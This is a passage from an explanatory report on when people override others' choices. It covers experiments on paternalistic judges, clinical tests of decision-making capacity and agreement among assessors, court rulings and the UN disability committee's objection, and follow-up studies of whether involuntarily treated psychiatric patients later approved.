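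Some people who leave a chooser free to decide may do so because they are happy with the mistake she is about to make, not because they respect her freedom. In a second study, Bartling and colleagues required some judges to choose one of the two options for the chooser, without letting them leave the decision to her. About 70% gave her the $4, and the rest gave her the gamble, although they knew she would have preferred the money. The researchers estimated that 34% of Americans would inform a chooser but not restrict her, 35% would do either, and 17.5% would do neither because they disagree with her about what is good for her.

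### When the judge knows what the chooser wants

Grossmann also asked judges to decide for a chooser who did not know the odds, after telling them which option she would want if she did. A judge who wanted only to give her what she wanted would impose that option or leave her alone. Judges who intervened did favour it, but their own preferences seemed to matter as well. Grossmann describes this with a simple formula for how good the judge thinks an option is:

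W = φU + (1 − φ)V

U is 1 if the judge prefers the option and 0 if he doesn't, and V is the same for the chooser. The weight φ is 0 for a judge who considers only the chooser's preference and 1 for a judge who considers only his own. Grossmann used the options that judges imposed to estimate φ at 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The influence of the two preferences also didn't differ significantly in a direct comparison. They seem to have mattered to a similar extent, but the interval is wide enough that either could have mattered considerably more. Grossmann reports a related result by Buckle and Luhan (2023), in which advisers who could override decisions in an investment game used both their own preferences and the investor's.

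Judges also favored the safe option more than their own preferences would explain. When judge and chooser both preferred the safe sum, judges who intervened imposed it in 43 of 54 cases (79.6%). When both preferred the lottery, judges who intervened imposed it in only 12 of 23 cases (52.2%), and in the other 11 they imposed the safe sum, which neither person wanted. These numbers are small, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. One explanation Grossmann considers is that a judge who imposes a lottery becomes responsible if it pays nothing. If so, some people may override others partly to avoid blame, and not every restriction reflects the judge's ideals.

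Grossmann's results also differ from those of Ambuehl and colleagues on how much false consensus matters. Judges in both experiments overestimated how many people shared their preferences. In Ambuehl and colleagues' Cologne experiment, the limits judges set were more closely related to what they expected others to choose than to their own patience. In Grossmann's second experiment, when judges did not know the chooser's preference, their own preferences predicted which option they imposed much better than their beliefs about other people did. Correcting a judge's beliefs about what most people want might therefore do little to stop him from imposing his own taste.

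### Keeping the chooser uninformed

A judge might also keep a chooser ignorant and then use that ignorance to justify overriding her. Grossmann tested this by letting judges decide whether to tell a chooser the odds. About half of the judges, selected at random, could also impose one of the options. About 80% of judges in each group told the chooser the odds. The share should have been lower in the group that could impose an option if judges were withholding the odds to justify an override.

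In a further, unplanned analysis, Grossmann found that 24% of the judges who withheld the odds also imposed an option, compared with 6% of those who revealed them. From this difference, he estimated that about 3.3% of judges withheld information strategically. The estimate is tentative because people who don't mind withholding information may also be more willing to impose an option, even if they don't do one for the sake of the other.

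Judges were also about 13 percentage points less likely to reveal the odds if they expected uninformed choosers to lean towards the option the judges preferred. The son is in this position, because his mother would get into the car if she remained uninformed. Most of the judges in Grossmann's experiment told the chooser what she needed to know, but unlike the son, they did not have a flight to catch.

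### Choosers who resemble the judge

A son knows much more about his mother than these judges knew about the choosers. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) tested a small part of this difference by varying how similar the chooser was to the judge. They used the four main menus from Cologne, with pounds instead of euros, and a representative sample of 600 American adults as judges. Each judge picked the four characteristics most important to his identity from a list of eight, which included religion, age and political affiliation. He then set limits for one chooser from the 10% most like him in these respects and one from the 10% least like him.

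Judges restricted similar and dissimilar choosers equally often, but apparently for different reasons. The limits followed the judge's own patience more closely when the chooser was dissimilar, and followed the judge's prediction of the chooser's pick more closely when the chooser was similar. Brütt and Ernst had not planned this analysis, and it requires separating judges' patience from their predictions, even though patient judges tend to expect patience from others. Before Brütt and Ernst adjusted for those expectations, the judge's own patience seemed to matter more with similar choosers.

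Choosers who shared a judge's characteristics tended to be similarly patient, while among dissimilar choosers the relationship was slightly reversed. It is therefore reasonable for judges to use their own preferences as a guide when the chooser is similar to them. In the adjusted analysis, however, judges did this more with dissimilar choosers, for whom it was misleading. Judges were also about 5 percentage points less likely to say that a restriction helped when the chooser was unlike them.

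The Americans removed at least one option from 59% of menus, compared with roughly 40% for the German students in Cologne. They withheld the most patient option about a quarter of the time, while the students did so only 5% of the time. They were least likely to remove the compromise in the middle. Brütt and Ernst suggest that the general public may be more inclined than students to push people towards a compromise. The strong preference for patience in Cologne may therefore not be typical, so treating it as common sense may be a mistake.

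The studies' findings on politics also differ. Brütt and Ernst found that Christians and, less clearly, Republicans were overrepresented among the judges who restricted most, and that these judges restricted dissimilar choosers more than similar ones. Bartling and colleagues found almost no difference between Republicans and other Americans. This may be because Bartling and colleagues' judges knew which option the chooser would want if she understood the odds, while Brütt and Ernst's judges had to form their own opinion of impatience. People with different politics may be about equally willing to interfere but disagree about what needs correcting. Brütt and Ernst also cite Doerrenberg and colleagues (2025), who found that groups restrict others less than individuals do.

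Sharing four characteristics with someone is very different from having known her for decades. The son has seen his mother make thousands of decisions and could ask her about them. None of these experiments tests whether such knowledge makes a judge more accurate or only more confident.

### Whether restrictions improve choices

The experiments with delayed payments cannot show whether restrictions left choosers better off. Someone who takes €4 today may be making a mistake or may need the money for dinner, and Ambuehl and colleagues take no position on whether the judges were right. Testing whether restrictions help requires a way to measure the quality of a choice independently of the judge's opinion.

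Døssing and Lassen (2019) used such a measure in *Suboptimal paternalism*, an experiment in which participants could restrict one another's choices. On average, restrictions made choices less efficient. More competent judges were more likely to impose restrictions that improved the chooser's welfare, but competence did not predict who would restrict. Some of the harm seems to have come from ill will, since less competent judges were more likely to impose unkind restrictions, and competent choosers were more likely to suffer them.

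Competent judges could improve a chooser's results, so these averages do not mean that every override was harmful. But a chooser could not infer from someone's willingness to step in that he knew better than she did. She would need separate evidence of his competence, such as his results when making the same kind of choice for himself.

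## Clinical studies of decision-making capacity

Doctors often want to give a treatment that the patient refuses. In many countries, the law lets them do so only if the patient lacks *decision-making capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An assessor must examine how the patient is thinking, apply criteria written by others, and give reasons that a court can check. Neither the son nor the judges in the economists' experiments had to do this. Researchers can also have several assessors examine the same patient and compare their answers, so medicine is one of the few fields where researchers have measured how well people judge another person's reasoning.

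### The legal test

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that a person has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise must show that the person lacks it. Under the Act, an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. This rule separates two of the four claims in a charge of irrationality. A doctor may be certain that refusing surgery serves the patient's goals badly (the mismatch claim) but still needs other evidence that faulty reasoning is the cause.

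*Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity* summarises what an English assessor must establish to find that a patient lacks capacity. Practical help with the decision must have failed, and the patient must have an impairment or disorder of the mind or brain. She must also be unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate her decision, though failing at one of these is enough. Most American jurisdictions use a slightly different list of abilities: understanding the information, appreciating one's own situation, reasoning about risks and benefits, and expressing a choice. Appreciation is included because a patient can explain what gangrene does and still deny that he has it. English assessors usually consider such denial when they assess the patient's ability to understand or weigh information.

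The son would have to tell his mother about the two beers before starting this procedure, because he cannot find out whether she can weigh information she has not heard.

Lawyers disagree about whether the test should require an impairment. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues recount in *Mental capacity* (2023) that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found the arguments finely balanced in the 1990s. It kept the requirement because it thought that protecting people from losing the right to decide too easily outweighed the risk of stigma. Ireland's newer law, in force since April 2023, has no such requirement. In England, if a stubborn man and a man with dementia gave equally poor reasons for refusing an operation, only the man with dementia could lack capacity under the Act.

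Doctors who find that a patient lacks capacity must still act in her best interests. *Freedom isn't free* (2026) explains that these include her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The improvement claim therefore needs evidence separate from the finding of incapacity. Few of these decisions reach a judge. As Ruck Keene and colleagues point out, the law protects a carer who takes reasonable steps to check a patient's capacity and reasonably believes both that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests. An assessor can meet that standard for a whole career without learning how often he was wrong.

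### A structured interview

Many clinicians and researchers assess capacity with a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, which Thomas Grisso, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) describes a 15 to 20 minute interview in which the clinician explains the patient's illness and treatment options, then finds out what he has understood, whether he thinks the information applies to him, how he is reaching his decision, and what he has chosen.

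Suppose a retired bus driver has a gangrenous toe. His surgeons want to amputate it and warn that the infection could otherwise spread and kill him. He refuses. The answers below are invented.

| Ability | What the clinician asks him | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | To explain the illness, the operation and the risks in his own words | "The toe's dead. If it stays on, the infection could kill me. The operation has risks too." | "They want to have a look at my foot." |
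| Appreciation | Whether he believes this is true of him | "Yes, it's my toe, and I know I might die of it." | "There's nothing wrong with it. The nurses paint it black at night." |
| Reasoning | How he compared the options | "I've had six operations. I'd rather have a few months at home than go through another." | "I want to live as long as I can, so the toe stays on." |
| Expressing a choice | What he has decided | "No operation." | "Yes. No. What did I say last time?" |

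In all the good answers, the man is refusing treatment. He could get full marks and die of an infected toe, because the interview assesses how he reaches his choice, not what he chooses. The poor answer on reasoning comes closest to showing irrationality, since he states a goal and then picks the option that defeats it. Even then, the clinician should ask another question, because the man may believe that he is likely to die on the operating table, as his brother did.

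The highest possible scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for choice, but there is no score below which a patient counts as incapable. The clinician has to decide whether the patient has capacity by considering the scores alongside a wider interview and the medical records.

Short tests of mental sharpness are a poor substitute for an assessment of capacity. Doctors often use the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, attention and similar functions. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) describes a patient who scored 29 but refused to let doctors investigate a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs. A psychiatrist judged her incapable. Of the 24 patients in the study who scored below the usual cut-off, the psychiatrist judged 16 capable.

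An interview requires the patient to talk. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a hospital psychiatrist recalls a man refusing treatment who understood the purpose of each question and answered with little more than yes or no. Another patient would discuss anything except her reasons for refusing urgent surgery. Psychiatrists were uneasy, but concluded that both had capacity, as the Act's presumption of capacity requires when evidence is missing.

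The psychiatrist Jacob Appel warns that an assessor who sees a patient only once may record a choice that conflicts with the patient's values, perhaps because the patient is angry with the staff that day.

### How far assessors agree

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called *kappa*. It is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance, then:

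kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Experienced doctors may disagree badly about a person's capacity when they have no structured way to judge it. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, had five physicians watch recordings of people answering questions about medical treatment. Agreement on capacity was 98% for healthy older people but only 56% for people with mild Alzheimer's disease, hardly better than chance. All five saw the same answers, so they must have disagreed about what the answers meant or how good they had to be.

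Structured tools seem to help assessors agree a great deal more. Bilanakis and colleagues cite a 2007 review by David Okai and colleagues of studies of psychiatric patients, in which the median kappa was 0.81 when assessors used such tools. In the Greek study itself, three psychiatrists scored the same 39 inpatients on the MacCAT-T, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.96 for expressing a choice to 1 for appreciation. *Project DECIDE II* (Athanasiadi, Thyrian and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement above 80% on each item of a tool adapted from the MacCAT-T for people with dementia.

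The Greek figures probably overstate how reliable the method is. Each psychiatrist interviewed 13 of the patients and scored recordings of the other 26, so all three scored the same conversations. Another interviewer might have explained the illness more clearly, or put a suspicious patient at ease, and got different answers. The psychiatrists also didn't have to decide who was capable, which is what Marson's physicians had disagreed about.

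Even perfect agreement between assessors would not show that they were right. Two doctors might both believe that anyone who refuses a life-saving operation must be confused. If they see 100 patients and ten refuse, both doctors will call those ten incapable and the other 90 capable. Their kappa will be 1, even though all ten may have been thinking clearly. Psychiatrists with the same training may agree because of that training, just as the son and his sister may agree about their mother because of their shared upbringing.

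### Ward doctors compared with specialists

Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing an assessor's verdict with a specialist's verdict or the result of a structured interview. *Sensitivity* is the share of incapable patients whom the assessor judges incapable, and *specificity* is the share of capable patients whom the assessor judges capable.

Fassassi and colleagues studied 195 patients soon after admission to a medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were unconscious or too impaired to communicate or to give their name or date of birth, so the researchers counted them as incapable without further tests. A senior psychiatrist interviewed the other 157 and judged 14 of them incapable. The ward staff gave their opinions separately. The table gives the published sensitivities as numbers of patients.

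| Assessor | Incapable patients caught, of 14 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident doctor | 5 | 35.7% | 96.5% |
| Nurse | 7 | 50.0% | 94.4% |
| Chief resident | 8 | 57.1% | 96.5% |
| "Majority" of the three | 11 | 78.6% | 94.3% |

Even the most experienced doctors missed 6 of the 14 incapable patients, and the psychiatrist disagreed with about 5 of their 13 findings of incapacity. With so few incapable patients, the doctors' true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 79%.

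Fassassi and colleagues conclude from the last row that a team does better than any individual. But the three assessors made only 20 correct findings of incapacity between them (5, 7 and 8). A majority requires at least two assessors, so the team could have correctly identified at most 10 patients, yet the table lists 11. The researchers may have counted some patients whose capacity only one assessor doubted, or the figures may contain a mistake. It is plausible that teams do better, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

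The figures also exclude the 38 patients who were obviously incapable. If the chief residents would have recognised all of them, they would have identified 46 of 52 incapable patients, a sensitivity of 88%. Doctors are much better at recognising incapacity in people who cannot think at all than in people who can hold a casual conversation but cannot weigh up an operation. Most of the disputed overrides in this report involve the less obvious kind of incapacity.

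Other studies find that doctors often miss incapacity. In a 2011 review, Laura Sessums and colleagues estimated that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and that clinicians recognised it in only 42% of them. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* (Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues, 2015) found a larger gap in Nagoya, Japan. Psychiatrists used a structured interview to assess 114 people aged 65 or over who were about to start chemotherapy or had just started it, and found some degree of incapacity in 28. The patients' own doctors noticed incapacity in three people, all among the 28.

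The kappa for this comparison is about 0.15, which is very low. The two assessments agreed on 3 incapable and 86 capable patients, or 78% of the total. Chance alone would produce 74% agreement, because both methods found most patients capable, so the kappa is (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74). The paper gives −0.54, which cannot be right, because it would mean that the doctors did far worse than chance.

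It is less clear that the doctors were wrong about the other 25 patients. The interview has five levels of competence, and Sugano and colleagues counted everyone below the top level as impaired. Half of the 28 were only one level below it. A doctor who thought such a patient could still decide about chemotherapy may have judged the patient's abilities correctly but set a lower threshold for competence. The psychiatrists did not always agree with each other either, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.72 for the 23 patients whom two of them assessed.

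*A pragmatist's guide to the assessment of decision-making capacity* (2019) suggests that when a patient is partly impaired, the assessor should consider how a finding either way would affect the final decision about whether to override the patient's wishes. This may help a doctor who has to act the same day. But if the wish to override a patient has influenced the finding that she lacks capacity, that finding is no longer independent evidence for overriding her.

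In all of these studies, "accuracy" means agreement with another assessor whom the researchers trusted more. If the Lausanne psychiatrist was too quick to find incapacity, some of the patients whose incapacity the ward doctors supposedly missed actually had capacity. If she shared the doctors' prejudices, they did worse than the figures suggest. Patients' opinions after they recover offer a partial independent check, though those have problems too.

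### Refusing and agreeing

Doctors may also be more likely to question a patient's capacity when the patient disagrees with them. Fassassi and colleagues say that busy clinicians often presume capacity unless the patient refuses treatment or is obviously impaired. In Nagoya, none of the patients with impaired capacity had refused chemotherapy, and Sugano and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the doctors noticed so little of the impairment.

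For *Tensions between policy and practice*, researchers watched practitioners in England decide whether to admit people to psychiatric hospitals against their will. In the only case where everyone agreed on a voluntary admission, the patient was willing to be admitted, and the practitioners described him as having capacity. The other patients had refused admission or asked to leave. Whenever practitioners recommended detention, they described the patient as unable to understand the illness or the need for treatment. However, the researchers saw no evidence of a formal assessment.

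These observations do not prove that refusing caused the doubts, because more seriously ill people may also be more likely to refuse. A better test would compare how often doctors assess patients who refuse with how often they assess equally impaired patients who agree. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* (2013) does not settle whether doctors are more likely to assess those who refuse.

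There is a reasonable case for checking refusals more carefully than consent. If a patient refuses an operation that would save his life, a mistake about his capacity could kill him, and doctors do not have time to interview every patient. Closer scrutiny need not lead to forced treatment. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* suggests that doctors may apply a different threshold to refusal than to consent, but the doctors in the cases it covers respected every refusal.

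Incapacity is easy to miss in patients who agree to treatment, because nobody overrides them. Bilanakis and colleagues suggest that apathy can make psychiatric patients go along with whatever treatment their doctors propose, even if they are not capable of deciding about it. These patients may be undergoing chemotherapy or taking powerful drugs without having really made a decision. A doctor who tests only patients who refuse can miss these cases, and is also using disagreement to decide whose reasoning to doubt, much as naive realists do.

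### When a court disagrees with psychiatrists

In 2015, King's College Hospital in London asked the Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Mental Capacity Act, for permission to treat a woman known as C. She was 50 and had damaged her kidneys by taking an overdose. She had a good chance of recovering with dialysis and would die without it, but she refused it. Psychiatrists told the court that she could not weigh the information about her chances. Her family said she had always lived by her own standards and dreaded growing old and losing what she called her sparkle.

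Mr Justice MacDonald decided that the hospital had not proved that C lacked capacity, and she died soon afterwards. He reasoned that a person can give a piece of information no weight because of her values and still be able to weigh it. He accepted that many people would find C's decision unwise or even immoral.

The psychiatrists and the judge mainly disagreed about why C gave so little weight to her hopeful prognosis. If her illness prevented her from taking it in, the cause claim was true. If she had taken it in but did not want the life it promised, she had unusual values, which her doctors had no right to correct. Her family could help with this question in a way that a bedside interview could not, because they knew what she had cared about before the overdose. The hospital had to prove its case and failed, so the ruling does not establish that she was reasoning well. A judge who gave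 more weight to the psychiatrists might have decided otherwise on the same evidence.

Ruck Keene and colleagues discuss a later case, *A Local Authority v JB*, in which experts agreed that a man known as JB could not understand, use and weigh the fact that a sexual partner must consent. To determine whether he had capacity, the courts first had to decide whether a partner's consent is part of the information that someone deciding to have sex must understand. The original judge left it out, but the Court of Appeal and then the Supreme Court included it. JB's abilities were the same throughout, so even a perfect assessment of them would not have settled the case.

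### The United Nations committee's objection

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected capacity tests altogether. The Committee monitors a convention that guarantees disabled people *legal capacity*, the right to hold and exercise rights, on an equal basis with others. Mental capacity is a person's decision-making skills, which vary. The Committee holds that the law must never take away someone's right to decide because those skills are poor or seem to be.

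Governments have removed that right because of a person's diagnosis, the bad consequences of her decision, or her poor decision-making skills. Most modern capacity law uses only the last test, but the Committee rejects even that one, because authorities apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because such tests presume an ability to "accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind". The Committee says governments should help people decide instead of overriding them, for example by providing plain language or a trusted supporter. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her supposed best interests.

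Ryan and Newton-Howes (2017), in *Authors' reply*, answer that psychiatrists, courts and everyone else assess other people's minds all the time, as when we decide that someone is lying or believe him when he says he is in love. They also imagine a man with mania who walks naked down the high street to save the world, and think it would be bizarre if nobody were allowed to stop him. They are right that people cannot avoid judging one another's minds, but doing this often is no evidence that people do it accurately. People also judge one another's biases all the time, and the experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that they often do it unfairly.

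Ruck Keene and colleagues offer a more modest defence, which is that capacity law was never meant to measure anything the way one measures blood pressure. No test score can show whether a specific person can make a specific decision, so the law requires a reasoned explanation that others can challenge. They compare this with assessing the age of a young asylum seeker who has no documents, which an English court called a "sophisticated and disciplined form of subjective assessment". The comparison is helpful but also a little worrying, because careful reasoning can still lead to the wrong age. Evidence of an asylum seeker's date of birth might later reveal such a mistake, but similar evidence is unlikely to emerge about a patient's capacity.

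The psychiatrist George Szmukler goes further, arguing that capacity tests are not unlawful discrimination, even if they affect disabled people more than others, because they use objective criteria and are a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, replies that his evidence for objectivity, a review of capacity measures by Grisso and Appelbaum, is open to dispute. She cites psychological research suggesting that people make up reasons for their decisions when asked, and that these rarely match how they decided. An assessor may therefore be testing whether a patient can argue convincingly, so an inarticulate person might fail where an articulate one who decided in the same way would pass.

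Flynn's argument is strongest against the part of the interview about reasoning and weaker against the other parts. The bus driver says that nurses paint his toe black, and an assessor can see that this belief is false without knowing how he reached his decision. A patient also does not need much eloquence to say what will happen if the surgeons leave the toe alone. An assessor could reduce the problem by relying more on what a patient knows and believes than on how well he argues.

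The dispute also concerns what to do when a person seems to want two incompatible things. Szmukler thinks an assessment of decision-making ability can help others decide how to respond when someone's present preference conflicts with her will. Flynn points out that an apparent conflict may just be a change of mind. She would rather let people plan for a crisis by writing an *advance directive* that takes effect when they enter hospital, when they behave in certain ways, or when several trusted supporters agree that they are in crisis. This only helps people who have written a directive. But it has an advantage for anyone who doubts that assessors can tell what others are thinking, since it is much easier to verify that a person has entered hospital than that she cannot weigh information.

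For everyone else, somebody still has to interpret what the person wants. Ruck Keene and colleagues object that abolishing capacity tests would only shift the disagreement to this interpretation. Two relatives who disagree about whether a man with severe dementia can refuse a feeding tube may disagree just as much about the best interpretation of his will, and the formal results on inferring goals from behaviour give no reason to expect that question to be easier. Flynn accepts that the process is uncertain. But under the Committee's approach, unlike under a capacity test, the decision-maker may not set aside a clearly expressed refusal because he thinks the person reasoned badly.

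The World Psychiatric Association calls the Committee's interpretation unconvincing and potentially extremely harmful to disabled people. Gerald Neuman, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues that it endangers many people with moderate or severe dementia. On the other side, Bartlett (2019) points out in *Will and preferences in the overall CRPD project* that countries wrote the convention because existing laws were failing to deliver human rights for disabled people.

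### The law in 2026

The Committee has not persuaded most courts. Ruck Keene and colleagues report that judges in England, the German Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights have all kept tests of a person's ability to make the decision in question. The Mental Capacity Act remains the law in England and Wales, and, according to *Freedom isn't free*, decision-makers there still apply its best-interests standard.

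The Committee may have softened its position. It recommended that Australia adopt a framework from a 2014 report by the Australian Law Reform Commission, which accepts tests of decision-making ability as long as the emphasis is on support. Ruck Keene and colleagues treat this as a change of position, although the Committee has not publicly withdrawn the general comment. *Held but not healed* (2026) still relies on the Committee's rejection of best-interests decisions to criticise coercion in psychiatry.

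*Tensions between policy and practice* notes that incapacity is not one of the legal criteria for detaining someone in a psychiatric hospital in England under the separate Mental Health Act. A patient with a mental disorder could therefore pass every part of a capacity interview and still be detained.

Some researchers now combine capacity tests with the kind of support the Committee wants. In the German trial that Athanasiadi and colleagues describe, researchers use plain language, keyword lists and cards for ranking priorities to help people with mild to moderate dementia or mild cognitive disorder decide whether to write an advance directive. They assess the capacity of those who choose to write one. They plan to recruit 150 people by January 2027 and test whether those offered this support have more autonomy and more valid directives than those who receive usual care.

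## Follow-up studies of people who were overridden

Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will one day see that the restrictions were right. Psychiatrists make a similar wager when they treat someone who has refused, but they may find out within weeks whether the patient agrees, because a researcher can ask her after she recovers. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls this the "thank you" test and cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought that their involuntary admission had been justified or that their treatment had helped.

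A patient's later approval is mainly evidence for the improvement claim, that the judge's alternative served her goals better than her own choice would have. It may also help in assessing the goal claim, since she can say what she wanted. It is much weaker evidence for the cause claim. A man with nowhere else to sleep may be glad he spent a month in hospital, whether or not he was reasoning badly when he refused.

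### What patients said afterwards

In 2006 and 2007, researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London interviewed 200 newly admitted psychiatric patients and found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. They saw 94 of these patients at discharge or after a month, whichever came sooner, tested their capacity again, and asked whether the right decisions had been taken on their behalf. Thirty-five had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83%) said yes. Of the 59 who had not, 49 could answer the question, and 20 of those 49 (41%) said yes.

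The 83% covers all 35 patients, 14 of whom had entered hospital without any use of legal powers, so it is not the approval rate among detained patients. Of the other 21 patients, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it, and 17 thought the decisions had been right. Four wished that doctors had not made some of the decisions.

Even a detained patient may not have been overridden. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If these patients approved of their admission, that would show only that they approved of something they wanted.

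A much larger study, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016), used data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Interviewers reached 1,353 of them after three months and asked them to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of these, 847 (62.6%) gave a rating above 5, which the researchers counted as approval. The remaining 37.4% therefore include people who were neutral.

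Patients whom staff had medicated by force were less likely to approve of their admission (57.7%, compared with 64.6% of the others). Force meant holding the patient down, or at least three staff members putting strong pressure on him. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for diagnosis, country and how ill patients were on admission. It may still be partly due to something they did not measure, since the patients most opposed to treatment are probably the most likely both to be medicated by force and to stay opposed. Patients who approved of their admission could also still think the forced injection was wrong. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026), many patients accepted in retrospect that they had needed inpatient or involuntary care, particularly to restore their nutrition, but they mostly described the experience negatively.

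Approval also varies widely by country. *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues) used an overlapping sample from eleven countries. Overall approval rose from 55% after one month to 63% after three, but the three-month figure ranged from 46% to 86% between countries. Differences in diagnosis, symptoms and social circumstances did not explain this. Psychiatrists in some countries may be much better at identifying patients who need detaining. But approval could also differ widely between countries where psychiatrists judge equally well, if patients expect different things of doctors or staff treat them differently.

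When blood leaks into the brain and clots, surgeons can deliver a drug that dissolves the clot, which may save the patient's life but leave her severely disabled. In *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues (2024) in Göttingen asked whether patients would, looking back, have consented to this operation. Of the 58 answers, 52 were yes, including those from all 27 patients who answered for themselves and 25 of the 31 relatives who answered for a patient. Even when the patient had died or been left badly disabled, 19 of 25 answers were yes. Most of these patients had presumably been too ill to decide for themselves, and deciding for them is easier to justify than acting against a stated preference.

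### The people who did not answer

All these percentages leave out people whom the researchers could not interview. The true share who approved is lowest if none of the missing people approved and highest if all of them did. If *a* of the people interviewed approved, *m* people are missing and the whole sample is *N*, the true share lies between *a*/*N* and (*a* + *m*)/*N*. For the ten-country study, these limits are 847/2,030 (42%) and (847 + 677)/2,030 (75%).

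| Study | Whole sample | Approved, of those who answered | If none of the missing approved | If all of the missing approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maudsley patients who lacked capacity on admission | 115 | 49 of 84 (58%) | 43% | 70% |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | 2,030 | 847 of 1,353 (63%) | 42% | 75% |
| Schwiddessen and colleagues | 312 | 52 of 58 (90%) | 17% | 98% |

Neither extreme is likely, but in all three studies the range starts below half, so the figures alone are not enough to show that most patients approved. The range for the ten-country study would be wider if it included the eligible patients who never joined, since only about 48% of eligible patients consented to take part.

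The 27 Göttingen patients who answered for themselves all approved, but the operation had worked out unusually well for them. Of the 312 patients who had it, 98 died in hospital, and many more died before the researchers called. These 27 had survived and recovered well enough to manage a telephone interview.

### Why approval is weak proof

Treatment may itself change how a patient answers follow-up questions. If a drug makes her calmer and more inclined to agree with her doctors, her agreement is partly an effect of the drug, and John Rawls warned against relying on consent that the intervention itself produced. Her new opinion may still be right, and she may be thinking clearly for the first time in months. But researchers can't tell from her approval alone whether she has recovered her judgement or adopted someone else's.

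Patients may also depend on the people interviewing them. In the ten-country study, 152 of those interviewed at three months were still in hospital, and a patient who wants to go home has a reason to say that the doctors were right. The Maudsley researchers told patients that their answers would not affect their treatment, but some patients on a locked ward will not have believed them. Pride could have the opposite effect, since a patient who at first insisted that he was sane may find it hard to take that back.

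The most serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. A patient who was in despair in March and well in May may credit the hospital, but some episodes end without treatment. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes*, found that involuntary patients made only limited health and social gains on average in the year after admission. Without a comparison group of similar patients who were left at home, we can't tell whether those admitted would have done worse there.

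The son could easily pass the "thank you" test. If he never confesses, his mother can't disapprove. If he drives her to the airport without incident and confesses at the gate, she might be relieved to have caught the plane and forgive him. But her relief would show only that they had arrived, which they probably would have done even if the drive was too dangerous to be worth it.

Disapproval does not by itself make an intervention wrong either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* returns to the man on Mill's unsafe bridge and supposes that he condemns the people who stopped him.

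Some philosophers have given later approval a larger role. Rosemary Carter argued in 1977 that a person's subsequent consent can justify a paternalistic act, and she included people who would consent if asked or given the relevant information. The idea was heavily criticized and became unpopular, though Chwang has since defended it. One objection is that a bicycle thief does not become a borrower when the owner later lets him keep the bicycle. That may be right about permission, but the owner's remark is still some evidence that he didn't much want the bicycle. Similarly, a patient's later approval could be evidence about her goals even if it cannot make the override permissible.

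### Comparing patients who regained capacity with those who did not

The Maudsley comparison is the strongest evidence against these doubts. Of the patients who had regained capacity, 83% approved, compared with 41% of those who still lacked it. If patients approved only to please the staff, the two rates should have been similar, because both groups had been in the same wards. The patients who still lacked capacity also tended to deny that they had needed help. Among those in this group who had been detained, 21 of the 31 who answered said doctors had decided for them when they could have decided for themselves.

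So approval seems to be related to recovery. But the two groups differed in whether treatment had apparently worked, as well as in how well they could think. A patient who is still ill after a month of unwanted treatment has good reason to doubt that it was right.

The capacity test may also have sorted patients partly by whether they agreed with their doctors. To pass, a patient has to appreciate her situation, which usually means accepting that she has been ill. Owen et al. (2013) found that among patients who understood the information well, appreciation mattered more to capacity in psychiatric settings and reasoning more in medical ones. Someone who insists that he was never ill is therefore likely to fail the test and to say that the doctors were wrong. This would produce a gap between the groups even if their reasoning were equally good. The six patients who regained capacity and did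 not say yes are also more interesting as a result, because the test would, if anything, have favoured people who agreed.

Two results from England complicate the idea that approval grows as people recover. Priebe and colleagues report that 50% of involuntary patients at 20 English hospitals approved of their admission after three months. In an overlapping sample, only 40% of the 396 patients interviewed after a year did. Patients who had been functioning better when they were admitted were less likely to approve. Perhaps they remembered a less severe crisis, or perhaps more of them should never have been detained.

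### Whether relatives know what a patient wants

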